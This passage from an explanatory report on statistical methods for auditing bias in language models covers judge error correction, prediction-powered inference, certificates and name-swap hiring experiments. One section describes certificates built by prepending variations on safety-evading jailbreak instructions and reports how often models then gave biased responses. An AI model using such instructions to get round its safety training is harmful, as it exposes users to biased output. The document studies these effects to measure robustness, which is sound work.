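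The problem matters less for chatbot letters, which rarely contain typos, than for customer complaints, staff emails or social media posts. If one group of writers uses more informal spelling than another, a weak judge could report more bias in that group's messages even if the content is the same. Ryu and colleagues recommend testing a judge on mildly noisy text that combines several kinds of error, because tests with a single kind underestimate the effect.

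### What reading adds to counting

Anyone comparing the bedtime stories that ChatGPT writes for women and men must first decide which features to record, because a story has no outcome to count. A language-model judge can record features such as tone, framing or missing viewpoints, which would be hard to specify as a list of words.

A judge can also suggest features that nobody had thought of. Eloundou and colleagues showed GPT-4o seven requests at a time, each with two responses, and asked it to describe any consistent differences between the two sets of responses, without telling it that one set was for women and the other for men. GPT-4o then merged similar suggestions and recorded which response in every pair better fitted each description. The researchers kept only the differences that were unlikely to be due to chance, using a statistical test adjusted for the number of features tested.

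The largest differences were small. Responses to women's names used more general language in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, and responses to men's names were slightly more technical. When people asked for stories, women's names more often produced female main characters, which some users might welcome. No single user could notice differences this small, and researchers reading a few hundred chats would probably miss them too. Using a model also let the researchers avoid reading users' private conversations.

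The statistical test shows that the responses differ in some way that affects the judge's labels, but not that the labels are correct. Eloundou and colleagues found that the judge's ratings of features such as simple language matched people's ratings only weakly, so people might not describe the difference as simpler language. A researcher could find out by having people label enough pairs for the same feature.

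A judge also evaluates only the text it receives. Kumar and colleagues tested seven models on several tasks about the same social groups and measured how often the models' answers matched a stereotype, excluding refusals. The average was 98% when models had to choose a group for a position or resource, but 54% when they had to say which of two scenarios was more plausible. The models behaved differently across these tasks, so a better judge would not reconcile the figures. An auditor has to choose tasks that resemble the way people will use the system.

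Developers often support a judge's verdicts by showing that another model agrees. Agreement is useful evidence that the verdicts do not depend on one model's quirks, but it does not show that they identify what people mean by "bias". Two models can make the same mistake because they learn from much of the same text and developers often give them the same rubric. If the rubric leaves out an important kind of bias, all judges that follow it will miss that kind.

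Two bias detectors can agree and still be wrong, even when they work very differently. In the translation study, Sayeedi and colleagues had people check 851 translations that both the rule-based program and the model judge had flagged. People found bias in only 299 of them, or 35%.

Adding more judges does not necessarily help either. In the best group of three that Romero-Arjona and colleagues tested, the individual judges were right 73%, 78% and 74% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 84% of the time. It was right 79% of the time, barely better than the best judge alone, which suggests that the three often made the same mistakes.

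Human labels are an imperfect standard because people would disagree about bias even with more careful instructions. For example, a conservative and a liberal may reasonably differ over which of two political essays is more persuasive. Averaging their ratings hides the disagreement, and a judge trained to match the average may satisfy neither. Eloundou and colleagues compared the judge with male and female raters separately and found a close match with both. Repeating the comparison with conservative and liberal raters would show whether a political grader's judgments of neutrality are closer to one group's than the other's.

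## Turning a model's verdicts into reliable rates

A model judge can rank responses sensibly and still be badly wrong about how many of them are good enough. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations, built on models from six families, with ratings by US workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation. The workers rated AI responses to everyday tasks from that occupation on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. On 4,501 test responses, all 33 configurations ordered pairs of responses better than chance. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

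In Lyu and Thompson's example, a paralegal rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a model judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge reproduces the order perfectly, but it would accept none of the summaries, while the paralegal would use three. In the audit, Claude Opus 4.7 produced the 3.0% figure by scoring responses about three points lower than workers did, on average. Llama-3.3-70B produced the 97.9% figure by giving almost every response the same score. A judge can also match the workers' average score and still accept the wrong share of responses. GPT-OSS-120B's average was within 0.12 points of the workers', but it accepted 78.4% of the responses because so many of its scores were close to the cut-off.

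The judges were unimpressive even at ordering the responses. The best judge with near-complete results matched the workers' order in 65.8% of pairs, counting ties as half. A simple statistical model of the words in each response, trained on other ratings, matched it in 64.3%. Only one worker rated each response, so some of these disagreements come from the workers' own inconsistency, but that could hardly explain the gap between 61% and 3%.

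The audit concerned the quality of work, but it also matters for bias because criteria such as demographic parity compare rates. An auditor who uses a judge to compare how a chatbot treats two groups is comparing the share of responses flagged for each group. A judge that accepts almost everything or almost nothing can hide a gap completely. If it accepts 3% of responses overall, its acceptance rates for two equally large groups can differ by at most 6 points, no matter how large a gap people would see.

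Choosing judges for the accuracy of their rates, rather than their ordering, reduces error. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly picked the best judge on one half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. Judges picked for their ordering misstated the acceptable share by 10.5 points on average, compared with 5.8 points for judges picked for getting the share right, whose ordering was only slightly worse. An error of 5.8 points is still larger than many of the gaps that bias audits look for, so the auditor also has to correct the figures.

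### From flags to a true rate

Suppose a bank's chatbot writes to older and younger customers, and 10% of its replies to each group are biased against people of that age. An auditor who does not know this uses a model judge to screen the replies. The judge flags 90% of the biased replies in both groups, so its sensitivity is 0.90. Its specificity is 0.95 for replies to older customers but only 0.85 for replies to younger ones. Perhaps younger customers write informally, the chatbot copies their style, and the judge flags that style as disrespectful.

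Of every 1,000 replies to older customers, 100 are biased, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 900 unbiased replies, or 45, so the flagged share is 13.5%. For younger customers, the judge again flags 90 of 100 biased replies, but it flags 15% of the unbiased ones, or 135, for a share of 22.5%. The auditor sees a 9-point gap between groups that the chatbot treats equally.

Write θ for the true biased share, p for the flagged share, Sp for specificity and J for Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). The earlier formula for the flagged share then simplifies to

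p = (1 − Sp) + J × θ

The flagged share starts at the judge's false alarm rate and rises by J points for each point of real bias. If the judge has the same error rates for both groups, the false alarms cancel when the auditor subtracts one share from the other, and the measured gap is J times the true one. With a J of 0.8, a real gap of 10 points would be measured as 8. Apart from sampling error, a false gap like the one the bank's auditor found can arise only if the judge's error rates differ between groups.

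Such differences are plausible. Ryu and colleagues found that a judge's verdicts can depend on writing style, and Majumdar and colleagues found that a judge's error rates can depend on the trait.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + Sp − 1)/J

The corrected rate is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 10%, for older customers and (0.225 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75, also 10%, for younger customers. The correction recovers the true rate in both groups because the auditor used each group's own specificity.

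### Sharing one correction between groups

Human labels are expensive, so the auditor may prefer to estimate the judge's error rates once, from a mixture of replies, and apply them to every group. If the mixture contains equal numbers of unbiased replies from each group, the pooled specificity is 0.90 and J is 0.80.

| | Older customers | Younger customers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True biased share | 10% | 10% | None |
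| Flagged share | 13.5% | 22.5% | 9 points |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 10% | 10% | None |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 4.4% | 15.6% | 11 points |

The pooled correction makes the comparison worse than no correction. It subtracts the same false alarm rate from both groups, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides by J, which enlarges it. A weaker judge has a smaller J, so the correction magnifies a false gap more.

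*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* demonstrates this on real data, where the shared correction clearly favors the less accurate model. The study compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correction widened the deficit from 11.5 points to 21.8.

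Both judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing the raw deficit of 12.7 points by 0.38 gives the 33-point deficit. Correcting each model's result with the judge's error rates for that model removed the confident wrong answer, but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because dividing by a J near zero magnifies sampling error.

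The study recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a shared correction. A large difference is a clear warning against using the shared correction, but a small one is only weak evidence that it is safe. On mathematics questions, the measured differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were practically tied. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

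These results compare two models, but the same algebra applies to comparing replies to two groups of people. A bias auditor therefore needs human labels from every group in the comparison, because labels from the majority group alone, or from a general benchmark, cannot show whether the judge's error rates are the same across groups.

### Prediction-powered inference

The auditor can also correct a flagged share without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures only the judge's net overcount on replies that people have labelled, and subtracts it from the flagged share in the much larger set that only the judge has read:

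estimate = flagged share in the large set − (flagged share − biased share in the labelled set)

For younger customers, the judge flags 22.5% of replies in the large set. In the labelled set, it typically flags 22.5% while people find bias in 10%, so it overcounts by 12.5 points. Subtracting this from the large-set rate gives an estimate of 10%. The estimate is correct on average, however bad the judge is, provided the labelled replies are a random sample of the same kind of replies. Labelling only flagged replies would break this condition.

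Being correct on average is not enough to make the judge useful, since the auditor could simply use the human labels and ignore the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas that allow a comparison. With m labelled replies and n others that only the judge has read, the variance of the PPI estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m

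where d is the share of replies on which the judge and the human label differ. The variance from human labels alone is θ(1 − θ)/m.

Suppose that for each group the auditor has 500 human labels and another 10,000 replies that only the judge has read. For older customers, the judge is wrong about 10% of the biased replies and 5% of the unbiased ones, so d is 5.5%. The standard error is √(0.135 × 0.865/10,000 + (0.055 − 0.035²)/500), or 1.1 points. With the human labels alone, it would be 1.3 points. For younger customers, d is 14.5%, and the standard error with PPI rises to 1.7 points. The table gives the distance from each estimate to either end of its 95% interval.

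| Method | Older customers | Younger customers | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | ±2.6 points | ±2.6 points | ±3.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, own error rates | ±2.5 | ±4.3 | ±4.9 |
| Plain PPI | ±2.1 | ±3.3 | ±3.9 |
| Tuned PPI | ±1.8 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 |

Plain PPI narrows the interval for older customers but widens it for younger ones. It also makes the comparison between the groups slightly less precise, despite using 20,000 extra verdicts. The auditor has to estimate the overcount from only 500 replies, and the judge's many mistakes about younger customers make that estimate noisy. This noise is larger than the sampling error that the extra verdicts were meant to remove.

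Chen and colleagues prove that when the judge is imperfect, Rogan–Gladen always has higher variance than plain PPI in large samples. Its one advantage is that it can reuse error rates estimated elsewhere. This saves labels only if the judge has the same error rates in the new setting, and the biology example shows how badly reusing them can go wrong.

The last row of the table uses a version of PPI that gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

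estimate = biased share in the labelled set + λ × (flagged share in the large set − flagged share in the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives roughly the plain version, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. Chen and colleagues derive the weight that minimises the variance. In the example, that weight is 0.62 for older customers and 0.37 for younger ones. With the best weight, the judge cannot make the estimate less precise, and a useless judge gets a weight of 0. The auditor has to estimate the weight from the same human labels, so this protection is only approximate when there are few labels. In the biology comparison, tuned PPI was the only corrected method to get the direction right, although it estimated Gemma's lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8.

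A different approach accepts a small bias in the estimate in return for less noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the biased share and the judge's error rates together, and limit each error rate to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This stops a small sample from producing absurd error rates. In their tests, it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that lets the judge's error rates vary with its confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

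Those savings are useful to a developer who wants a good estimate from few labels, but less so to an auditor who needs a guarantee. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals for the plausible ranges, so a range will quite often exclude the true error rate. The estimate is then biased, and the auditor cannot tell in which direction.

None of these methods can correct errors in the human labels. If annotators overlook condescension towards older customers, PPI will underestimate how often it occurs, with a narrow interval around the wrong rate.

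### How many human labels a judge can save

Tuned PPI makes the bank's comparison about as precise as 840 human labels per group would, when the auditor paid for 500. No better judge-based correction is waiting to be discovered for this design. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method using a random sample of human labels and a yes-or-no judge can beat it. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the human labels can do the work of at most

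1/(1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For older customers ρ² is 0.56 and the limit is 2.3 times. For younger customers it is 0.29 and the limit is 1.4.

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem concerns models that are at least as good as the judge. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model's responses are good, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels. They were thinking of new models that outperform the older models grading them, but the limit also matters for bias screening when most replies are unbiased. If 90% of replies are unbiased, a rule that called every reply unbiased would agree with people 90% of the time. A judge has to beat that rule to have any chance of saving more than half the labels. The bank's judge beats the rule for older customers, with 94.5%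 agreement, but not for younger ones, with 85.5%.

This becomes harder as the bias gets rarer. OpenAI estimated that harmful stereotypes appear in about 0.1% of ChatGPT's responses. At that rate, a judge would have to agree with people on more than 99.9% of responses for the limit of one half not to apply. For the hiring firm's letters, 5% of which are biased, the judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity could at best make 500 human labels as informative as about 625 labels without the judge.

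Agreement also puts only a loose limit on the error in a rate. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can overstate or understate a rate by 5 points. If it overstated the rate for older customers and understated it for younger ones, it would create a false gap of 10 points despite 95% agreement for both groups.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on a general-knowledge benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, the limit on savings was below a factor of two, and often far below, in every case but one, when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. They note several ways a judge can do better than the theorem allows, including when judging is much easier than the task itself or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Extracting an outcome from a text, as Bhargava and colleagues' judge did, is an easy judging task,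 but deciding whether a polite letter is condescending usually isn't.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested whether using a judge takes fewer human labels than having people check a random sample directly. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs, and corrected the verdicts with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Only 6 pairs would have saved any human labels on a text benchmark, and none would have on a benchmark with images.

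In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B and reduced the number of human labels needed by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved everything would have been right almost as often. Tuned PPI would have avoided most of the extra labeling because it can give a bad judge's verdicts little or no weight.

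Even these figures overstate the savings from using a judge. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor can choose how many correct and incorrect answers to label, and they leave out the work of finding them. When 10% of replies are biased, people have to read about 1,000 to find 100 biased ones. The cost of running the judge reduces the savings further.

Lyu and Thompson also tried adjusting their judges' scores to match the workers' ratings, which removed nearly all of the error in the average. But the best adjusted scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so they could reduce the standard error of an estimate by at most about 4%. Adjusting the estimated chance of acceptance brought the overall acceptable share to within 0.1 points of the workers' figure, but a constant that ignored the judge did about as well. In both cases the accuracy came from the human labels,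 so getting an overall rate right after such an adjustment is no evidence that the judge can tell good responses from bad ones.

### Choosing which replies people check

A judge can also help by guiding which answers people check. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers into bands by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking a random sample from each band. Weighting each band's result by the band's size gives a valid estimate even if the stated confidence is badly wrong, because people supply all the labels. With 200 labels spread in proportion to band size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, whereas a simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points.

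Spreading the labels equally across the bands raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in a few large bands that received too few labels. An auditor could sort letters by a bias judge's score in the same way. Reading mostly high-scoring letters is a good way to find examples of bias, but to estimate a rate, the auditor must also sample low-scoring letters and weight the results.

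In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) decide whether to send each item to a person as it arrives. Their system uses the judges' verdicts and the items people have already labelled to estimate how uncertain the human label is. It then selects items at random, with a higher probability for more uncertain ones. A selected item that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times in the estimate, which stops the uncertain items from dominating. Every item must have some chance of selection, including those whose labels seem certain from the judges' verdicts.

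The method also remains valid if the auditor checks the interval after every label and stops for any reason. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the auditor fixed the number of labels in advance. Someone who checks it every day and stops when it first excludes zero will find false gaps much more than 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues instead produce a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals. At the 95% level, the probability that all of them contain the true rate is at least 95%.

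On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot responses, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the strongest competing method needed about 1,100. An ordinary 95% interval reaches that width with about 385 random labels when the true rate is near 50%, but its 95% coverage holds only if nobody uses interim results to decide when to stop labeling.

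Continuous checking suits a bank that wants to monitor its chatbot for months, but the guarantee assumes that all the items come from one unchanging source. If the bank updates the chatbot in March, the labels from February describe a different system, and the auditor would have to start again. To compare age groups, the auditor would also need a separate sequence for each group.

### Judges calibrated for many groups

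Correcting a rate does not change the individual verdicts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the judge's confidence in each verdict, using multicalibration, which extends calibration to many overlapping groups. Its judges predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They have known weaknesses, such as favouring longer answers, answers shown first, or answers from their own model family. The paper treats each weakness as miscalibration within a group of cases. For example, if a judge is 80% confident in the longer answer across a group of cases, but people prefer that answer in only 60% of them, the judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points for that group.

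Errors can cancel out if a judge is overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. The paper therefore divides confidence into bands, measures a group's average error within each band, and defines the judge's bias for that group as the largest of these averages in absolute value. A correction algorithm trained on human preferences then adjusts the judge's confidence until little error remains for any group the algorithm can identify.

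If the algorithm has data on who belongs to a group, the paper proves a bound on the remaining bias. The bound is roughly the leftover error the algorithm allows, divided by the share of all cases that fall in both the group and the confidence band. The bound is therefore weaker for small groups. A leftover error of 0.1 percentage points over all cases could mean an error of 5 points for a group that makes up 2% of them.

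The algorithm can also protect unnamed groups, because it uses a numerical summary of the text that may contain traces of group membership. The bound then has extra terms. One multiplies the part of the judge's error that the summary misses by the part of group membership that it misses, so the bound stays small if the summary captures either one well. This term disappears if the group is named. Otherwise it is unavoidable in general, which the paper proves by constructing cases where the bias is exactly that large.

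A bank that worries about age should therefore give the algorithm each customer's age group instead of relying on the text to reveal it. In the paper's tests on five sets of human preferences, the method reduced errors for both named and unnamed groups and improved the judge's predictions. Those groups were defined by features of the answers, so applying the method to demographic groups would require new human labels and a new test.

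A bias judge with well-calibrated confidence for every group would give correct rates without further correction, as long as the auditor averages the confidence. Counting the replies with confidence above 50% could still give a wrong rate. If the judge correctly gave every reply to older customers a 10% chance of being biased, the average would be 10% but the count would be zero. Lyu and Thompson had a related problem. After they adjusted their judges' scores to match the workers' average and applied the cut-off of 7, the acceptable share was still typically wrong by 10.7 points.

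### Certificates for language models

PPI estimates how often a chatbot's replies were biased in a particular collection. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers certificates that also cover untested prompts, provided they come from a distribution the user has specified. Each certificate gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's responses to a randomly drawn set of prompts will show no bias. The prompts in a set are identical except for the group they mention, in cases where the group should not affect the answer.

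The procedure needs no access to the model's internals. It draws 50 sets of prompts independently from the distribution, sends each prompt to the model, and runs a bias detector on the responses to each set. It then counts the sets in which the detector found no bias and calculates a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for their proportion. This standard method produces intervals that contain the true proportion at least 95% of the time.

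Fifty sets are too few to show that bias is rare. If the detector flags none of them, the interval runs from 93% to 100%, so as many as 7% of sets could still produce a flag. Raising the lower bound to 99.9% would take about 3,700 sets without a single flag. Each certificate also has a 5% chance of missing the true probability, so an auditor who issues 250 of them should allow for about a dozen misses.

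Chaudhary and colleagues built certificates around 250 sentences about professions, with a male or female subject, and 48 stereotypes about black or white people. Each certificate covers one of these prompts with random text added in front. Some additions were meaningless strings, and others were variations on instructions people use to get round a model's safety training. Without additions, the detector found the models unbiased on at least 99% of the profession prompts. With variations on the safety-evading instructions, the average lower and upper bounds on the rate of unbiased responses were 22% and 42% for Mistral-7B, 80% and 96% for GPT-4, and 92% and 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024.

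The certificates describe average behaviour over the chosen additions, so a determined attacker could find additions that produce worse behaviour. They are also a poor guide to ordinary use, since a bank's customers seldom begin a question by trying to defeat the chatbot's safety training. The bank could define its own distribution by sampling real questions at random and varying the customer's age. The certificate would then cover future questions as long as they resembled the past ones.

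The results also depend on the detector, which the user chooses. For the profession prompts, Chaudhary and colleagues used a classifier that measures how favourably a text portrays someone, and counted a large difference between the two responses as bias. Three people labelled each of 490 pairs of responses, and the detector matched the majority label for 76% of the pairs. When a model refused both prompts, the detector could count the pair as unbiased.

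The certificate bounds the probability that this detector reports no bias, and the 95% confidence accounts only for sampling error. If a detector raised no false alarms but caught only half of the biased sets, a certified limit of 7% on the flag rate would allow a true bias rate as high as 14%. Rogan–Gladen and PPI could convert the flags into an estimate of bias as judged by humans, but both would require human labels for responses to the same distribution of prompts.

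The bank would not need the detector for a single certificate. People can read the responses to 50 sets in an afternoon, and the same interval applied to their verdicts would bound the probability that people find no bias. A detector becomes necessary at the scale of Chaudhary and colleagues' work, which required responses to 14,900 sets for one model and one kind of addition.

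## Experiments that change only a name

A bias certificate for a chatbot needs a detector or a person to decide whether two passages of text differ unfairly. If a system returns a decision instead of text, the auditor can compare the decisions directly. In a name-swap experiment, the auditor sends the system cases that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, and counts how often the decision changes.

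### From job advertisements to language models

Social scientists developed these experiments to study human employers. Researchers cannot tell from employment records alone whether employers discriminate, because employers know things about applicants that researchers do not. Some researchers sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews instead, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was about. Written applications avoid both problems, and British researchers were using them by 1970.

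Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They gave half of them very white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half very African-American-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white-sounding names received one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with African-American-sounding names received one for about every 15. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, only the names could explain the gap.

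Strictly speaking, Bertrand and Mullainathan measured the effect of how a name sounds. They picked names that were distinctive in Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago which race each one suggested, and dropped names such as Jerome that many people did not associate with the expected race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute. It may also suggest social class, so an effect of names is not purely an effect of race.

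The method is much easier to use with language models. An employer might notice the same résumé arriving under eight names, but a researcher can send a model each version in a separate request, and repeat each request to see how much the answers vary by chance.

### What a name swap measures

A name swap measures how much a sign of group membership changes a system's decisions. It does not measure how often the system selects each group. The hiring firm's program interviewed 50% of men and 34% of women. Suppose the auditor resubmits the women's applications under men's names and the program now interviews 36% of them. The gap then has two parts:

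gap in selection rates (16 points) = effect of the name (2 points) + difference between the applications (14 points)

The experiment reveals only the 2 points. The other 14 come from other differences between the men's and women's applications, which could be relevant qualifications or career breaks that the program penalises for no good reason.

A program can therefore pass a name-swap test and still fail demographic parity. Suppose the firm deletes all names and interviews everyone with five unbroken years of work, which 50% of the men and 34% of the women have. Swapping names would change nothing, but the impact ratio would still be 0.68. Conversely, a program that added enough points for a woman's name could equalise the selection rates but would fail a name-swap test.

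In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used both methods on applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They had GPT-3.5 rate each applicant from 1 to 5 and calculated impact ratios. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than white applicants. White applicants had the higher rate when a 4 was enough, and the rates were nearly equal when a 3 was enough. The ratios were imprecise, and a gap between groups could come from bias or from real differences in qualifications.

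The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. The eight models they tested generally gave somewhat higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where one of the researchers works, reports the same pattern across 11 models and says the differences were often just a few percentage points. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the cause may be developers' efforts to train bias out of their models.

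Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the original applications hardly changed the impact ratios. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what was left, so a hiring model could in principle penalise a group without seeing a name. A test that only swaps names would miss this, and would also miss bias against a way of writing. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which language models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

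Removing the direct effect of group membership may still leave much of the gap between groups. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, scored people in a census dataset, then changed their sex, race and age group to those of the advantaged groups and scored them again. Correcting the decisions that differed between the two scorings raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to the four-fifths level that US regulators use as a warning sign. The remaining features, such as education and working hours, also carried information about group membership.

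### How many cases an experiment needs

Suppose the auditor wants to be able to detect a 2-point effect. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size if it exists. That second figure is the experiment's power. Meeting both requires the true gap to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error. If the system selects about half of each group and the cases are independent, the number of cases needed in each group is

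n = 2.8² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.02² = 9,800

Detecting a 1-point gap would take four times as many. The 801 Texas applicants included about 360 Black and 310 white people. At a selection rate near 50%, a sample that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more, which explains why the impact ratios were so imprecise.

Pairing reduces the number greatly. When the same application appears under two names, a strong one usually succeeds both times and a weak one fails both times. Those pairs contribute nothing to the gap, which depends only on the pairs that get different decisions. If a share s of pairs get different decisions and the true gap is g, the experiment needs

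pairs = 2.8² × (s − g²) / g²

Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) provide a realistic value for s. They sent each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious applications for real US jobs, identical within each pair except for a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, gave different decisions in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. At that rate, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 1,130 pairs, or 2,260 requests instead of 19,600. If decisions differed in 20% of pairs, detecting the same gap would take about 3,900 pairs.

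GPT-3.5-turbo made 1,396 split decisions, of which 953 favoured the white name and 443 the Black name. The difference of 510 across all 24,024 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Each job appeared in four pairs, so the pairs were not fully independent. Gao, Jiang and Yan therefore also calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole job postings, and their conclusions held.

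Testing many gaps also raises the chance of a false finding. An auditor who runs 36 independent tests at the 5% level on a system with no real gaps has an 84% chance of at least one false finding (1 − 0.95³⁶). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which caps the chance of any false finding at 5%. With this correction, two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names were no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. Any such correction reduces the power to detect real gaps. With 36 tests and the Bonferroni correction, detecting a 2-point gap with independent cases takes about 20,000 cases per group, roughly twice as many as without the correction.

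### Three kinds of decision, three formats

Name-swap experiments often disagree. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* lists earlier experiments in which models gave the worst advice to Black women or favoured white over Hispanic job applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether question format could explain the disagreement. An earlier study of charitable aid found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

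Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles without names for each of three tasks: hiring, lending and medical triage. They paired each profile with 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated profiles from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked profiles four at a time. The study took 40,726 requests.

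For each task and format, the researchers planned to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's, for a total of 36 comparisons. None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the reversal between rating and ranking did not appear. The table compares the hiring results for Black and white names.

| Format | Difference for Black names | 95% interval |
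| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Ranking of four | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |

The interval for ratings just excludes zero, which would have counted as a finding if it had been the only test. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that Black names may have a small, consistent advantage in ratings, about half the size of the one in the charity study.

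The order of the applications mattered at least as much as the names. Being listed first improved an application's ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance. The order did not distort the comparisons between races, because each race appeared equally often in each position.

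One of the study's checks nearly produced a false finding. When the researchers reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring cases, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. The schedule for this subset had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. On the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01. An auditor who tests only some combinations of names and applications has to check that every group gets equally strong applications.

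### Detection limits and planted disparities

A null result means little if the experiment could not have found the effect. The smallest effect an experiment can detect with 80% power is 2.8 times the standard error. For hiring, this limit was 0.06 points for ratings, 0.5 percentage points for yes-or-no decisions and 0.25 positions for rankings. The largest ranking penalty in the charity study was 0.067 positions, so the hiring rankings could easily have missed a penalty of that size.

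Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected rankings of another 12,000 hiring applications, which lowered the detection limit to 0.07 positions. They then ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out an effect larger than a margin chosen in advance. For hiring, the test ruled out a difference between Black and white names of more than 0.052 positions in either direction, which is within the 0.067 margin. The detection limits for ranking in lending and triage were 0.13 and 0.23 positions, so a penalty of the published size remains possible in those settings. The researchers disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first results.

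They also tested their analysis by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and trying to recover them.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but only the two larger disparities had intervals that excluded zero. Planting a disparity tests the analysis, just as letters known to be biased test a model judge's sensitivity. It can expose mistakes that a calculated detection limit would not, such as a program that mixes up the group labels.

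### When models recognise the test

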